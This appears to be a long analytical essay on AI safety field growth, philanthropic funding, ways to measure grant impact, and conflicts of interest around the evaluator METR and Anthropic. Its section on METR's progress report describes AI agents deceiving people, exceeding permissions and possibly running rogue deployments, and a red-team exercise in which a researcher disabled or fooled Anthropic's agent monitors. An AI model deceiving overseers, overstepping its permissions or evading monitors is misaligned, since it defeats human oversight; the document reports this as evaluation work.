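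The 2025 figure is probably too low. McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations and then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A member of the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded replied that it had about 18 full-time technical researchers, while McAleese had listed 10. They also said that many academics do safety work without belonging to a safety organisation, and that the list left out Chinese groups. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had consistently risen, and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, which would be roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

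Safety researchers at AI companies are hard to count from outside. McAleese's list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred at most.

No full count of the field for 2026 seems to exist. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 people, including those who work on policy. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought the estimate was too low but had no better number.

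### More papers, mostly from elsewhere

Growth is much steeper when measured by papers. Safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. A language model sorted all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, so the boundary of "safety" is imprecise, but that cannot easily explain a 25-fold rise.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
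|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

Most of the increase came from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a visible connection to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. The number of papers with a visible connection therefore grew 30-fold, while the number without one rose from 4 to about 800.

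Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, about 5% of the total. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. These counts leave out some grants and all indirect influence, such as when a professor takes up a problem after reading a donor-funded paper. MATS led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation tracked in the analysis, which is the clearest sign that spending on training has produced research.

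Conference acceptance shows that reviewers found a paper competent and new, which is a low standard for research meant to prevent a catastrophe. Counting accepted papers also misses a lot of safety work. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers are about AI control and 5 are about model organisms, though donors have promoted both areas. Researchers in these areas often publish reports or blog posts instead.

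A larger field does not imply better research. McAleese argued in 2022 that output should rise in proportion to the number of researchers, using Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly people publish. If C people publish one article each, about C/X^n people publish X articles. With C = 80 and n = 2.3, which fitted posts on a forum for alignment research, 80 people publish once, 16 publish twice and 6 publish three times. Doubling C doubles each of these numbers, and so doubles total output.

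But this result assumes that n stays fixed, meaning that newcomers will be as productive as the people already there. If the most motivated researchers joined first, or if newcomers cannot find mentors, output will grow more slowly than headcount. The formula also counts a trivial post and an important one equally.

### Money has grown faster than people

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled in 2025, from $168 million in 2024. Its giving across all causes rose by only a little over 50%, according to Berger. Longview's giving also more than doubled in 2025, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*.

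If the number of researchers grows by 30% a year and Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, its funding per researcher will be about three and a half times what it was in 2024. Part of this increase comes from multi-year grants, which are counted in full before most of the people they pay for join the field. Part of it may be real and useful, if each researcher now has more computing power.

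One worry is that funders are paying more for the same people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that much of the increase in American government research spending went into higher salaries, because the supply of scientists could not expand quickly. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30% to 50% too high. Safety groups also struggle to find experienced staff, and Coefficient Giving is encouraging them to raise pay.

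Funders could tell these explanations apart by publishing how much of their money goes to salaries, computing and reserves, and how many people it supports. If spending per person rose mostly because of computing, the field would be doing more experiments. If it rose because of salaries, it would matter whether the higher pay had attracted people from outside the field.

### Is talent or money the tighter limit?

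In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees and published answers from 59 who had agreed to share them. One question asked them to choose, from a list of 14, up to three areas that it was most important to give significantly more resources. About 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy and policy received many more votes.

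The organisers also reported broad agreement that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. They drew this from memos that attendees had written for the meeting, not from a survey, so there is no percentage to report. The sample was also narrow. One critic guessed that the kind of people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on these risks, and said that the organisers had chosen them partly because they shared certain beliefs.

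One rejected applicant, commenting on Coefficient Giving's recruitment post, complained that organisations advertise a desperate shortage of people, turn nearly everyone away, and then tell qualified applicants that there isn't enough money to take them. The complaint is understandable, since by one estimate 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers that McAleese counted a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

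Both sides can be right because they are talking about different people. Many beginners want to do research, but too few people can supervise them. Jobs in operations may attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom have management experience and also know the field well. More money would let some fellowships take more beginners, but it would do little for a nonprofit that already offers a competitive salary and has spent six months looking for a head of operations.

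The commenter who extrapolated to 1,400 people also questioned whether grantmakers were scarce. If there were about 50, there would be one for every 28 people in the field, many of whom work for companies or governments and don't need grants. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant comparison was with the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them, and that finding or creating good projects was harder than handing out money. The commenter answered that if money is so plentiful, perhaps some grantmakers should do the research themselves. This is a fair point about anyone who could do either job well, and the ratio of grantmakers to people in the field doesn't show which job such a person should do.

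### Why growth does not show that grants worked

McAleese predicted in 2022 that the field would keep growing, and more funding was only one of his reasons. He also expected advanced AI to seem more plausible, which would make more people worry about it, and present systems to become more like the dangerous ones, which would make experiments easier. Both have happened. AI companies also hired rapidly. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and a company that has grown that much can afford a safety team without donors.

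Some related research grew with little help from AI safety donors. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched academic databases for papers up to 2019 and found that the number increased significantly from 2015. Their definition of the field was much broader and included privacy, fairness and making AI decisions explainable. They attributed the growth mainly to practical uses of AI in areas such as medicine and transport.

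The timing of the recent rise also weakens the case for crediting philanthropy. The number of safety papers at the main conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after FTX's collapse had removed one large funder and led Open Philanthropy to pause most new commitments in the area. Earlier grants may have paid to train some of the researchers, but the release of ChatGPT, in the same month that FTX failed, explains the rise at least as well.

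The field's growth can also attract money, because funders give more when they receive better applications. In a few cases, such as the Berkeley centre, the grant clearly mattered. These cases show that grants can enlarge the field, but not how much of its total growth came from grants.

### A model that turns on one assumption

Some organisations have tried to calculate the funding's effect because it has not been measured. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models of several field-building programmes, including some of its own. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship for promising young people, an online course, a university group and stipends for undergraduates. A companion model covers a prize competition, a workshop and a social event for people already working in machine learning.

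The models estimate how many extra "quality-adjusted research years" each programme produces. An analyst estimates how many participants will become safety researchers, subtracts those who would have done so anyway, and adjusts their future work for quality and relevance. The analyst also has to decide how much less a year of research is worth if it happens later. The centre identified this choice as an important point of disagreement.

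In a simplified example with invented numbers, a course persuades one undergraduate to become a safety researcher, starting in five years and working for ten. A workshop that costs the same persuades one experienced scientist to work on safety for the next three years. The two do equally good safety research, and neither would have done any without their programme.

| Loss of value for each year of delay | Course for undergraduates | Workshop for scientists |
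|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 3.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |

The course is more than three times as good as the workshop if the date of the research doesn't matter, but clearly worse if research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years would choose a high discount rate and favour the workshop. A survey of participants couldn't settle which rate is right, because that depends on what AI will be like in ten years.

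The cost of producing a researcher matters just as much. Another analyst assumed that $30,000 produces one new researcher who does ten adjusted years of work, or 333 years per $1 million. The analyst thought this was close to the centre's own figure for its course. Rough assumptions about MATS suggest that an additional researcher costs between $174,000 and $435,000, which would reduce the result to between 23 and 57 years per $1 million.

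Readers also had trouble with the centre's comparison cases. One did not understand why funding a scientist for five years was worth 87 adjusted years of research, while funding a doctoral student for the same period was worth 8. A commenter asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the centre's own opinions, which is what a donor would most need to know. The centre said that the models should inform decisions rather than determine them. The models are useful for identifying which disagreements matter, but they cannot show that a programme worked.

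### What other sciences have found

Economists have better evidence on what grants do in other fields, especially medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to move scientists to a new subject. He used competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reserves money for a particular topic and invites applications. He compared these topics with scientists' previous work and looked at who applied as the sums on offer varied. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly, but that the competitions attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output might be worth more than the added cost.

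This suggests that a call for AI safety proposals will mostly attract people who already do similar work, and that drawing in others will be expensive. But the cost may be lower in AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and staff, while a machine learning researcher can often study deception with the same models and code. Some people also move because they fear what AI might do, a motive with no close equivalent in most NIH competitions.

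*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines whether it is better to fund people or projects. It compares 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants for specific projects. The institute supports its scientists for at least five years, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure.

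After adjusting for differences between the groups, the economists estimated that the institute's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The institute's scientists were also 35% more likely to publish papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which is consistent with taking more risks.

These results favour general support over narrow project grants for researchers with an excellent record. They provide little evidence about beginners, since everyone in the study had already succeeded. The institute also didn't choose its scientists at random, and it gave them prestige and generous funding as well as freedom, so the study can't show that freedom alone caused the results.

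The history of the NIH budget shows the risk of increasing research funding too quickly. Congress roughly doubled the budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then let it stagnate. Universities had meanwhile built laboratories and hired researchers, who all needed grants. The success rate for applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Freeman and Van Reenen concluded in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the rapid rise and subsequent slowdown had caused serious problems, particularly for young researchers.

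Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments doubled in one year, whereas the NIH's budget took five. A foundation can avoid part of the NIH's problem by promising several years of money at the start, which Congress rarely does. But the rest of the problem remains if the organisations it enlarges have no other source of funding when the promised money runs out.

### How funders could measure their effect

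The most practical test is to compare applicants just above a funding line with those just below it. Suppose a funder scores 300 applicants and can afford 100 grants. The applicant ranked 95th is probably much like the one ranked 105th, but only the first gets a grant. If the two groups differ several years later, the grant is the most likely reason.

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used this method on NIH applicants. A typical grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more paper over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. One likely reason is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere, which a donor would want to know when judging whether a grant made a difference. AI safety applicants have fewer other sources of funding, so grants might have a larger effect on them.

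An AI safety funder should measure whether people are still doing safety research after two and five years, what other funding they found and what they produced. To judge quality, it could ask experts to rate each person's best work without knowing who had received a grant. It should also track people who leave. *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that narrowly missing an NIH grant raised young scientists' chance of disappearing from the NIH system by more than 10%. Those who stayed later published more influential papers than the narrow winners, so someone who studied only those who stayed could conclude that rejection was good for research.

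The main obstacle is small sample sizes. If 60% of the people who narrowly won a grant stayed in the field and 40% of those who narrowly missed did, a study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UK AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. Even a comparison of all 60 with the other 41 could reliably detect only a gap of about 28 percentage points or more. MATS could get close to 95 people per group in a year by including 30 from each side of the admissions cutoff in each of its three cohorts. Smaller funders would have to combine their data.

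A lottery would give clearer evidence of what grants achieve. A funder could fund its strongest applicants as usual, reject the weakest, and choose at random among those it couldn't rank. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded small research grants by lottery among applications that meet its standard. Where reviewers are guessing between similar applicants, the funder loses very little by choosing at random.

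Comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them requires records of rejected applicants. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, but it lists only winners, so outsiders can't use it to find the people who nearly won. Funders would have to give researchers every applicant's score, requested amount and decision, along with the funding cutoff. They could share names with one university team under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the combined results. They would need to ask applicants for permission on the application form, so they would have to start before the next round.

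Comparing applicants just above and below the funding cutoff would reveal little about Coefficient Giving's largest grants, because a grant like the $160 million to start Resolution has no narrowly rejected applicants to compare. For such grants, a funder could publish a forecast when it commits the money, as Open Philanthropy did for the Berkeley centre, and later report how many of the new staff came from other safety groups.

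## Can research be independent of the AI wealth that pays for it?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. He suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one evaluator. Within days Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success because its donors' wealth included Anthropic shares. The dispute that followed mixed up several kinds of conflict of interest, which bias research in different ways and need different safeguards.

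### Four kinds of tie

An evaluator may go easy on a company that pays it, because the company can hire someone else next time. METR avoids this by taking no money from AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work, as in larger and older industries. Evaluators who charge companies also need fewer donors. The risk of leniency is smaller if a third party chooses the evaluator and the company pays a fixed fee before anyone knows the result.

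A donor who owns shares in the company creates a weaker and less visible conflict. The evaluator gains nothing directly when the shares rise, but the donor may prefer to fund research that doesn't threaten their value. Even without instructions, researchers who hope for a renewal can guess what would annoy the donor and study something else. Donors can reduce this pressure by selling the shares or promising several years of funding at the start.

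Personal and career ties can bias people who don't care about money. An evaluator may be slow to suspect a friend, or may hope to work for the company one day. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Former employees are useful because they know how the companies train and test their models. An evaluation organisation can keep staff off reports on companies where they have worked or have friends, and ask someone without those ties to check the work.

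Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the company needs its permission to study an unreleased model. The company can withhold records that would make it look bad, or end the arrangement after an embarrassing report. A contract can protect the evaluator's right to publish, but the company can still refuse to sign another one unless a law prevents it.

### The accusation

Bass (2026) said he had audited Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. He argued that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures Foundation, that the foundation funded most of the organisations around METR, and that METR therefore could not afford to harm Anthropic. His post had drawn nearly 5 million views when Protos, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, reported on it. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* states that the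 outlet had not checked whether the claims were true.

Some of them are true, but the chain gets weaker as it approaches METR.

| Bass's claim | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz gave Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | Forbes reported the gift and Moskovitz confirmed it | Confirmed |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Forbes estimated that the stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic | $7.7 billion was the most they could be worth at the company's May valuation |
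| Good Ventures Foundation holds them | Moskovitz says they are in "our foundation" | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| They are most of its portfolio | Its latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't name Anthropic | Unverified, and doubtful for September |
| Its money pays for METR | A critic traces $10 million to METR through another organisation | Unverified |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Contradicted by METR |

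The $7.7 billion figure is 0.8% of $965 billion, the value investors put on Anthropic in May 2026, so Bass presented an upper limit as a minimum. He also claimed that the stake had been worth $500 million about 16 months earlier. That amount is Forbes's estimate, but Protos dates it to November 2025.

Even at $7.7 billion, the shares would probably have made up less than half of Good Ventures' portfolio. Their share would have been about 44% if the foundation's tax filing left them out or valued them at about $500 million, and if its other assets kept their value. At Anthropic's offering price in November, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $11 billion, or slightly more than half of the portfolio. Moskovitz and Tuna could settle the question by naming the nonprofit and publishing the size of its holding.

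Moskovitz replied to the accusation, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." This answers the charge that he profits personally, but a foundation whose shares rise in value can give away more money and gain influence. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. That matters less than it may seem, because Coefficient Giving directs most of Good Ventures' grants regardless of who holds the shares.

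### How much of METR's money comes from Anthropic's investors?

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. Critics appear to have traced only $10 million of this to Good Ventures. Gyges (2026) claims in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR received the $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that RAND was always expected to pass the money to METR but admits having no proof. If the whole $10 million came from Good Ventures, it would be 14% of METR's new commitments.

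The true share from Anthropic's investors could be higher. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its sources of support. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the fund distributes, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt and Moskovitz also invested in that round. METR also receives money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and donors to those funds may own AI shares too. METR's public list doesn't include amounts, so outsiders can't add up these contributions.

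Other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British AI Security Institute, have no obvious stake in Anthropic's success. METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, which combines money from many donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million of the $38 million for its joint work with RAND on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

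On these figures, a fall in Anthropic's share price seems unlikely to threaten METR. Suppose an unfavourable METR report reduced Anthropic's value by 10%. A foundation with $17.3 billion in total, including a $7.7 billion stake in Anthropic, would lose $770 million, or about 4.5% of its assets. If it cut all its grants in proportion, METR would lose about $450,000 of the $10 million, less than 1% of its recent commitments. A displeased donor could do more damage by refusing to renew, but METR would still have the other 86% of those commitments.

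The same argument is more worrying for Redwood Research, which relies much more on Coefficient Giving and helped to investigate OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so a foundation with Anthropic shares could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI as well as from leniency towards Anthropic. That doesn't mean that Redwood's findings were biased.

Bass also said that the same donors fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and that its articles increase public fear of AI and so create demand for evaluators. The claim about funding is well supported. According to Protos, Coefficient Giving's public archive lists $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says that donors do not control its journalism. Shared funding doesn't show that the articles are wrong or that their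 writers were trying to help Anthropic.

### Free models and staff donations

METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule is stricter than its earlier position in an undated fundraising appeal, when it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR also wrote in the appeal that it needed donations partly to compete with AI companies for researchers. By refusing employees' gifts, METR gives up money from many people who care about its work and are about to become very rich.

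METR has still accepted free tokens and access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Gyges objects that tokens are worth cash, and that an organisation that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them is not financially independent.

METR uses free tokens from AI companies both to test their models and to do general research and engineering. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and charging for those tokens would make the evaluator pay to scrutinize the company. But METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens it uses for its other work, and that work would suffer if a company withdrew them. METR could publish what each company's tokens would have cost at normal prices and how much it used for each purpose. It could then use donors' money to buy the tokens for its own research.

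### Has METR gone easy on Anthropic?

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them.

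One of the tests was particularly unflattering to Anthropic. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, which is reassuring because current models have to do much of their hard thinking in writing.

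These findings count against the idea that METR hides Anthropic's faults. They count less against Bass's wider theory, because he also accuses this network of exaggerating AI's dangers. Alarming and reassuring reports both fit his theory, so almost nothing METR published could refute it. A better test would be to remove the companies' names from METR's evidence and ask a second team, with no ties to those companies, to judge how serious each problem was. If METR consistently rated Anthropic's problems as milder than the second team did, that would be evidence of favouritism.

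### The October agreement with Anthropic

METR's earlier arrangements with the companies were looser. In an older statement, it called its first tests of unreleased models informal and said it did not yet have formal agreements guaranteeing access.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic said it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information.

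These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

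METR had already commented on a company's redactions in its review of Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2026). It assessed all five individually. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought none of the missing passages would have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about text they can't see, but they know how much is missing and the stated reasons for it.

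Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic's agreements have three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing a chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review. Until then, SecureBio has a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic, even if it takes no money from the company.

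METR's position could also change. The agreement Anthropic announced in September was for eight weeks, and Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges replied that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can dismiss METR, and that about 35 employees could not monitor a company with thousands. The October terms give METR considerable freedom to report what it sees but no power to make Anthropic fix a problem.

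### What funding bias looks like when someone measures it

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

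The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and somewhat better on one. A reader who checked each paper carefully might therefore have found nothing wrong. Companies can influence a result before a study begins, by choosing a weak competitor to test against or an outcome on which their product does well.

Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the manufacturer-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, so different companies' trials reached contradictory conclusions about which drug was better.

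Bias can also enter after a trial ends. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the records of 74 trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, only three appeared with results that matched the regulator's judgment. Another 11 appeared in articles that made the results look positive, and 22 were not published.

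This research suggests that control over test design and publication deserves at least as much attention as the source of the money. METR's right to publish without approval protects against the kind of suppression Turner's team found, a protection that an evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier lacks. Turner's team could find the missing trials because companies had to report them to a regulator. A similar public register for AI evaluations would list each test before it began, so outsiders could see which results were never published.

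The medical figures are a poor guide to the size of any bias at METR. Most concern manufacturers that sponsored studies of their own products. They don't measure what happens when a donor owns shares in the manufacturer and the researcher receives the money through another organisation.

### Will donors with AI shares support work that slows AI companies?

A donor can bias a field by funding some questions and ignoring others, even without influencing any results. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer included the accusation in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, although Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

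The concern has grown as Anthropic's employees have become richer. One commenter on an effective altruism forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be reluctant to act against the source of their wealth. The publication Transformer said it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would receive little money from these donors.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, has acknowledged part of the problem. He wrote that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. He led work on a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit without shares in the company might meet that requirement even if it relies on large shareholders for donations.

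Karnofsky also argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and he may be right that companies will adopt them more readily. But someone whose wealth depends on a company's growth has an extra reason to find that argument convincing, which is why critics call it motivated reasoning.

There are counterexamples. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, yet he wants legal limits on AI development and funds groups that campaign for them. Moskovitz offered money to Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, two of the best-known advocates of stopping the development of superhuman AI. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI is weaker evidence, because it made its main grants before Anthropic existed.

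These examples show that AI investors sometimes pay for work that could reduce the value of their shares, but not how often they reject such work for that reason. Coefficient Giving, for instance, may have turned down PauseAI because it disagreed with the group's strategy. Its predecessor already preferred to work with developers when it funded OpenAI in 2017, four years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

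That history suggests that beliefs may matter more than shares. Many of the people who founded these companies, invested in them or made grants around them already thought that safety-minded people should help build advanced AI. If Moskovitz and Tuna sold all their Anthropic shares, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers would probably still hold that view, and PauseAI would still have to persuade them.

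### Possible remedies

Publishing donors' names is easy, but names alone don't show how much each donor gave. MATS lists what it received from each source, and METR could do the same. If donors also disclosed large holdings in the companies their grantees study, anyone could calculate what share of an evaluator's income came from people with a stake in its findings.

As worded, METR's rule on refusing money excludes a junior Anthropic engineer with a few thousand dollars to give, but not a former executive with billions of dollars in shares. It doesn't cover Moskovitz either, because he was never an employee. A better rule would exclude anyone who holds more than a set amount of stock in a company METR assesses, whether or not they work there. METR might then have to turn away some of the donors who have supported the field longest.

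A cap on each donor's share of funding would let an evaluator keep some of that money. If no donor could supply more than 20% of METR's $71 million, the limit would be $14.2 million, so the $10 million that Gyges traced to Coefficient Giving would be allowed. To be useful, the cap would have to treat all donors with large stakes in the same company as one donor. The cap would be impractical for a group with a single funder, such as Resolution, which would have to close or shrink until it found others.

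Pooled funds such as the Audacious Project make it harder for one donor to punish a grantee, because someone else decides where the money goes. But a pool can hide who paid. If most of its donors own AI shares, pooling their money won't make the evaluators it funds less dependent on AI wealth. Pools that support evaluators should disclose who their donors are and how much each gave.

An endowment would free an evaluator from having to ask donors to renew their grants. An evaluator that spent $30 million a year would need an endowment of about $750 million if it withdrew 4% annually. That is far more than METR has raised, but a small part of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The evaluator would have to sell any donated AI shares immediately, or it would own a stake in the companies it tests. A permanent endowment could also keep an ineffective evaluator running forever. Guaranteeing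 ten years of funding instead would cost at most $300 million, before inflation, and most donors who became unhappy with the evaluator would get over it before the money ran out.

Public funding avoids dependence on private shareholders, and METR already receives some through the British AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments may want their own country's companies to win, or dislike an evaluator's politics. According to Infobae, METR's critics include David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration. A multi-year grant from an independent public body would be safer than one a minister could cancel.

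Unlike donors, governments can also require the largest developers by law to admit qualified evaluators. The law could let an outside body choose the evaluators and could protect their right to publish. Anthropic could then object to a redaction decision or appeal against a finding, but it couldn't end the inspection by declining to renew a contract.

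## Does reliance on a few funders narrow the field?

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. A funder that large can narrow a field even if it owns no AI shares and never tells researchers what to find.

### Influence without orders

Funders influence the field most visibly through their lists of research topics. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy starred the areas it most wanted to fund and warned that it would set a high bar for three others. A researcher with one idea in each group would sensibly develop the starred one. If many researchers do the same, the other areas lose people even if Open Philanthropy rejects no one.

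Personal networks narrow the field further. A grantmaker who doesn't know an applicant asks trusted colleagues, many of whom came through the same programmes. Coefficient Giving funds most of MATS, where some fellows learn to investigate grants for Coefficient Giving. A group that relies on one donor to renew its funding also has reason to check with that donor before changing direction.

Applicants often don't learn why a funder rejected them, so they guess. If several theorists wrongly conclude that a funder dislikes theory and switch to testing models, the funder receives few theoretical proposals and may conclude that the area has little talent.

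A large funder's mistakes also affect more of the field. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it was slow to act on its view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made some grants in the meantime. Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, blamed a shortage of grantmakers. He added that when staff looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. There may have been few such projects, or researchers may have stopped preparing them because the funder seemed uninterested.

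Donors do not fully control the agenda, however. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, found that funding and research attention rarely coincided. Interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The grant total probably leaves out a lot of support, because general grants don't name a topic and Anthropic pays for its own interpretability research. But the mismatch fits the view that companies also decide what researchers study.

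### What a dominant funder can do well

A funder with a large, steady budget can support research for years at a time. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley centre two successive five-year grants, long enough for a student to start and finish a doctorate. Such a funder can also support unfashionable work. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2016 partly because it wanted the field to include people who thought differently, even though most of its reviewers were unimpressed.

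One funder can also coordinate projects that separate donors might duplicate or overlook. For example, Open Philanthropy gave evaluators tools for two different dangers by supporting Cybench, which tests cyber abilities, and LAB-Bench, which tests abilities in biology.

Donors have also let researchers work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A donor can fund a talented person who has no doctorate and studies a subject no journal wants, but that person's work may then never reach a hostile referee who would have caught a mistake.

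### Ahmed and colleagues' study

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community produces knowledge and recruits members. It analyses online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Lead author Shazeda Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team began with the FTX Future Fund when looking at who does AI safety work.

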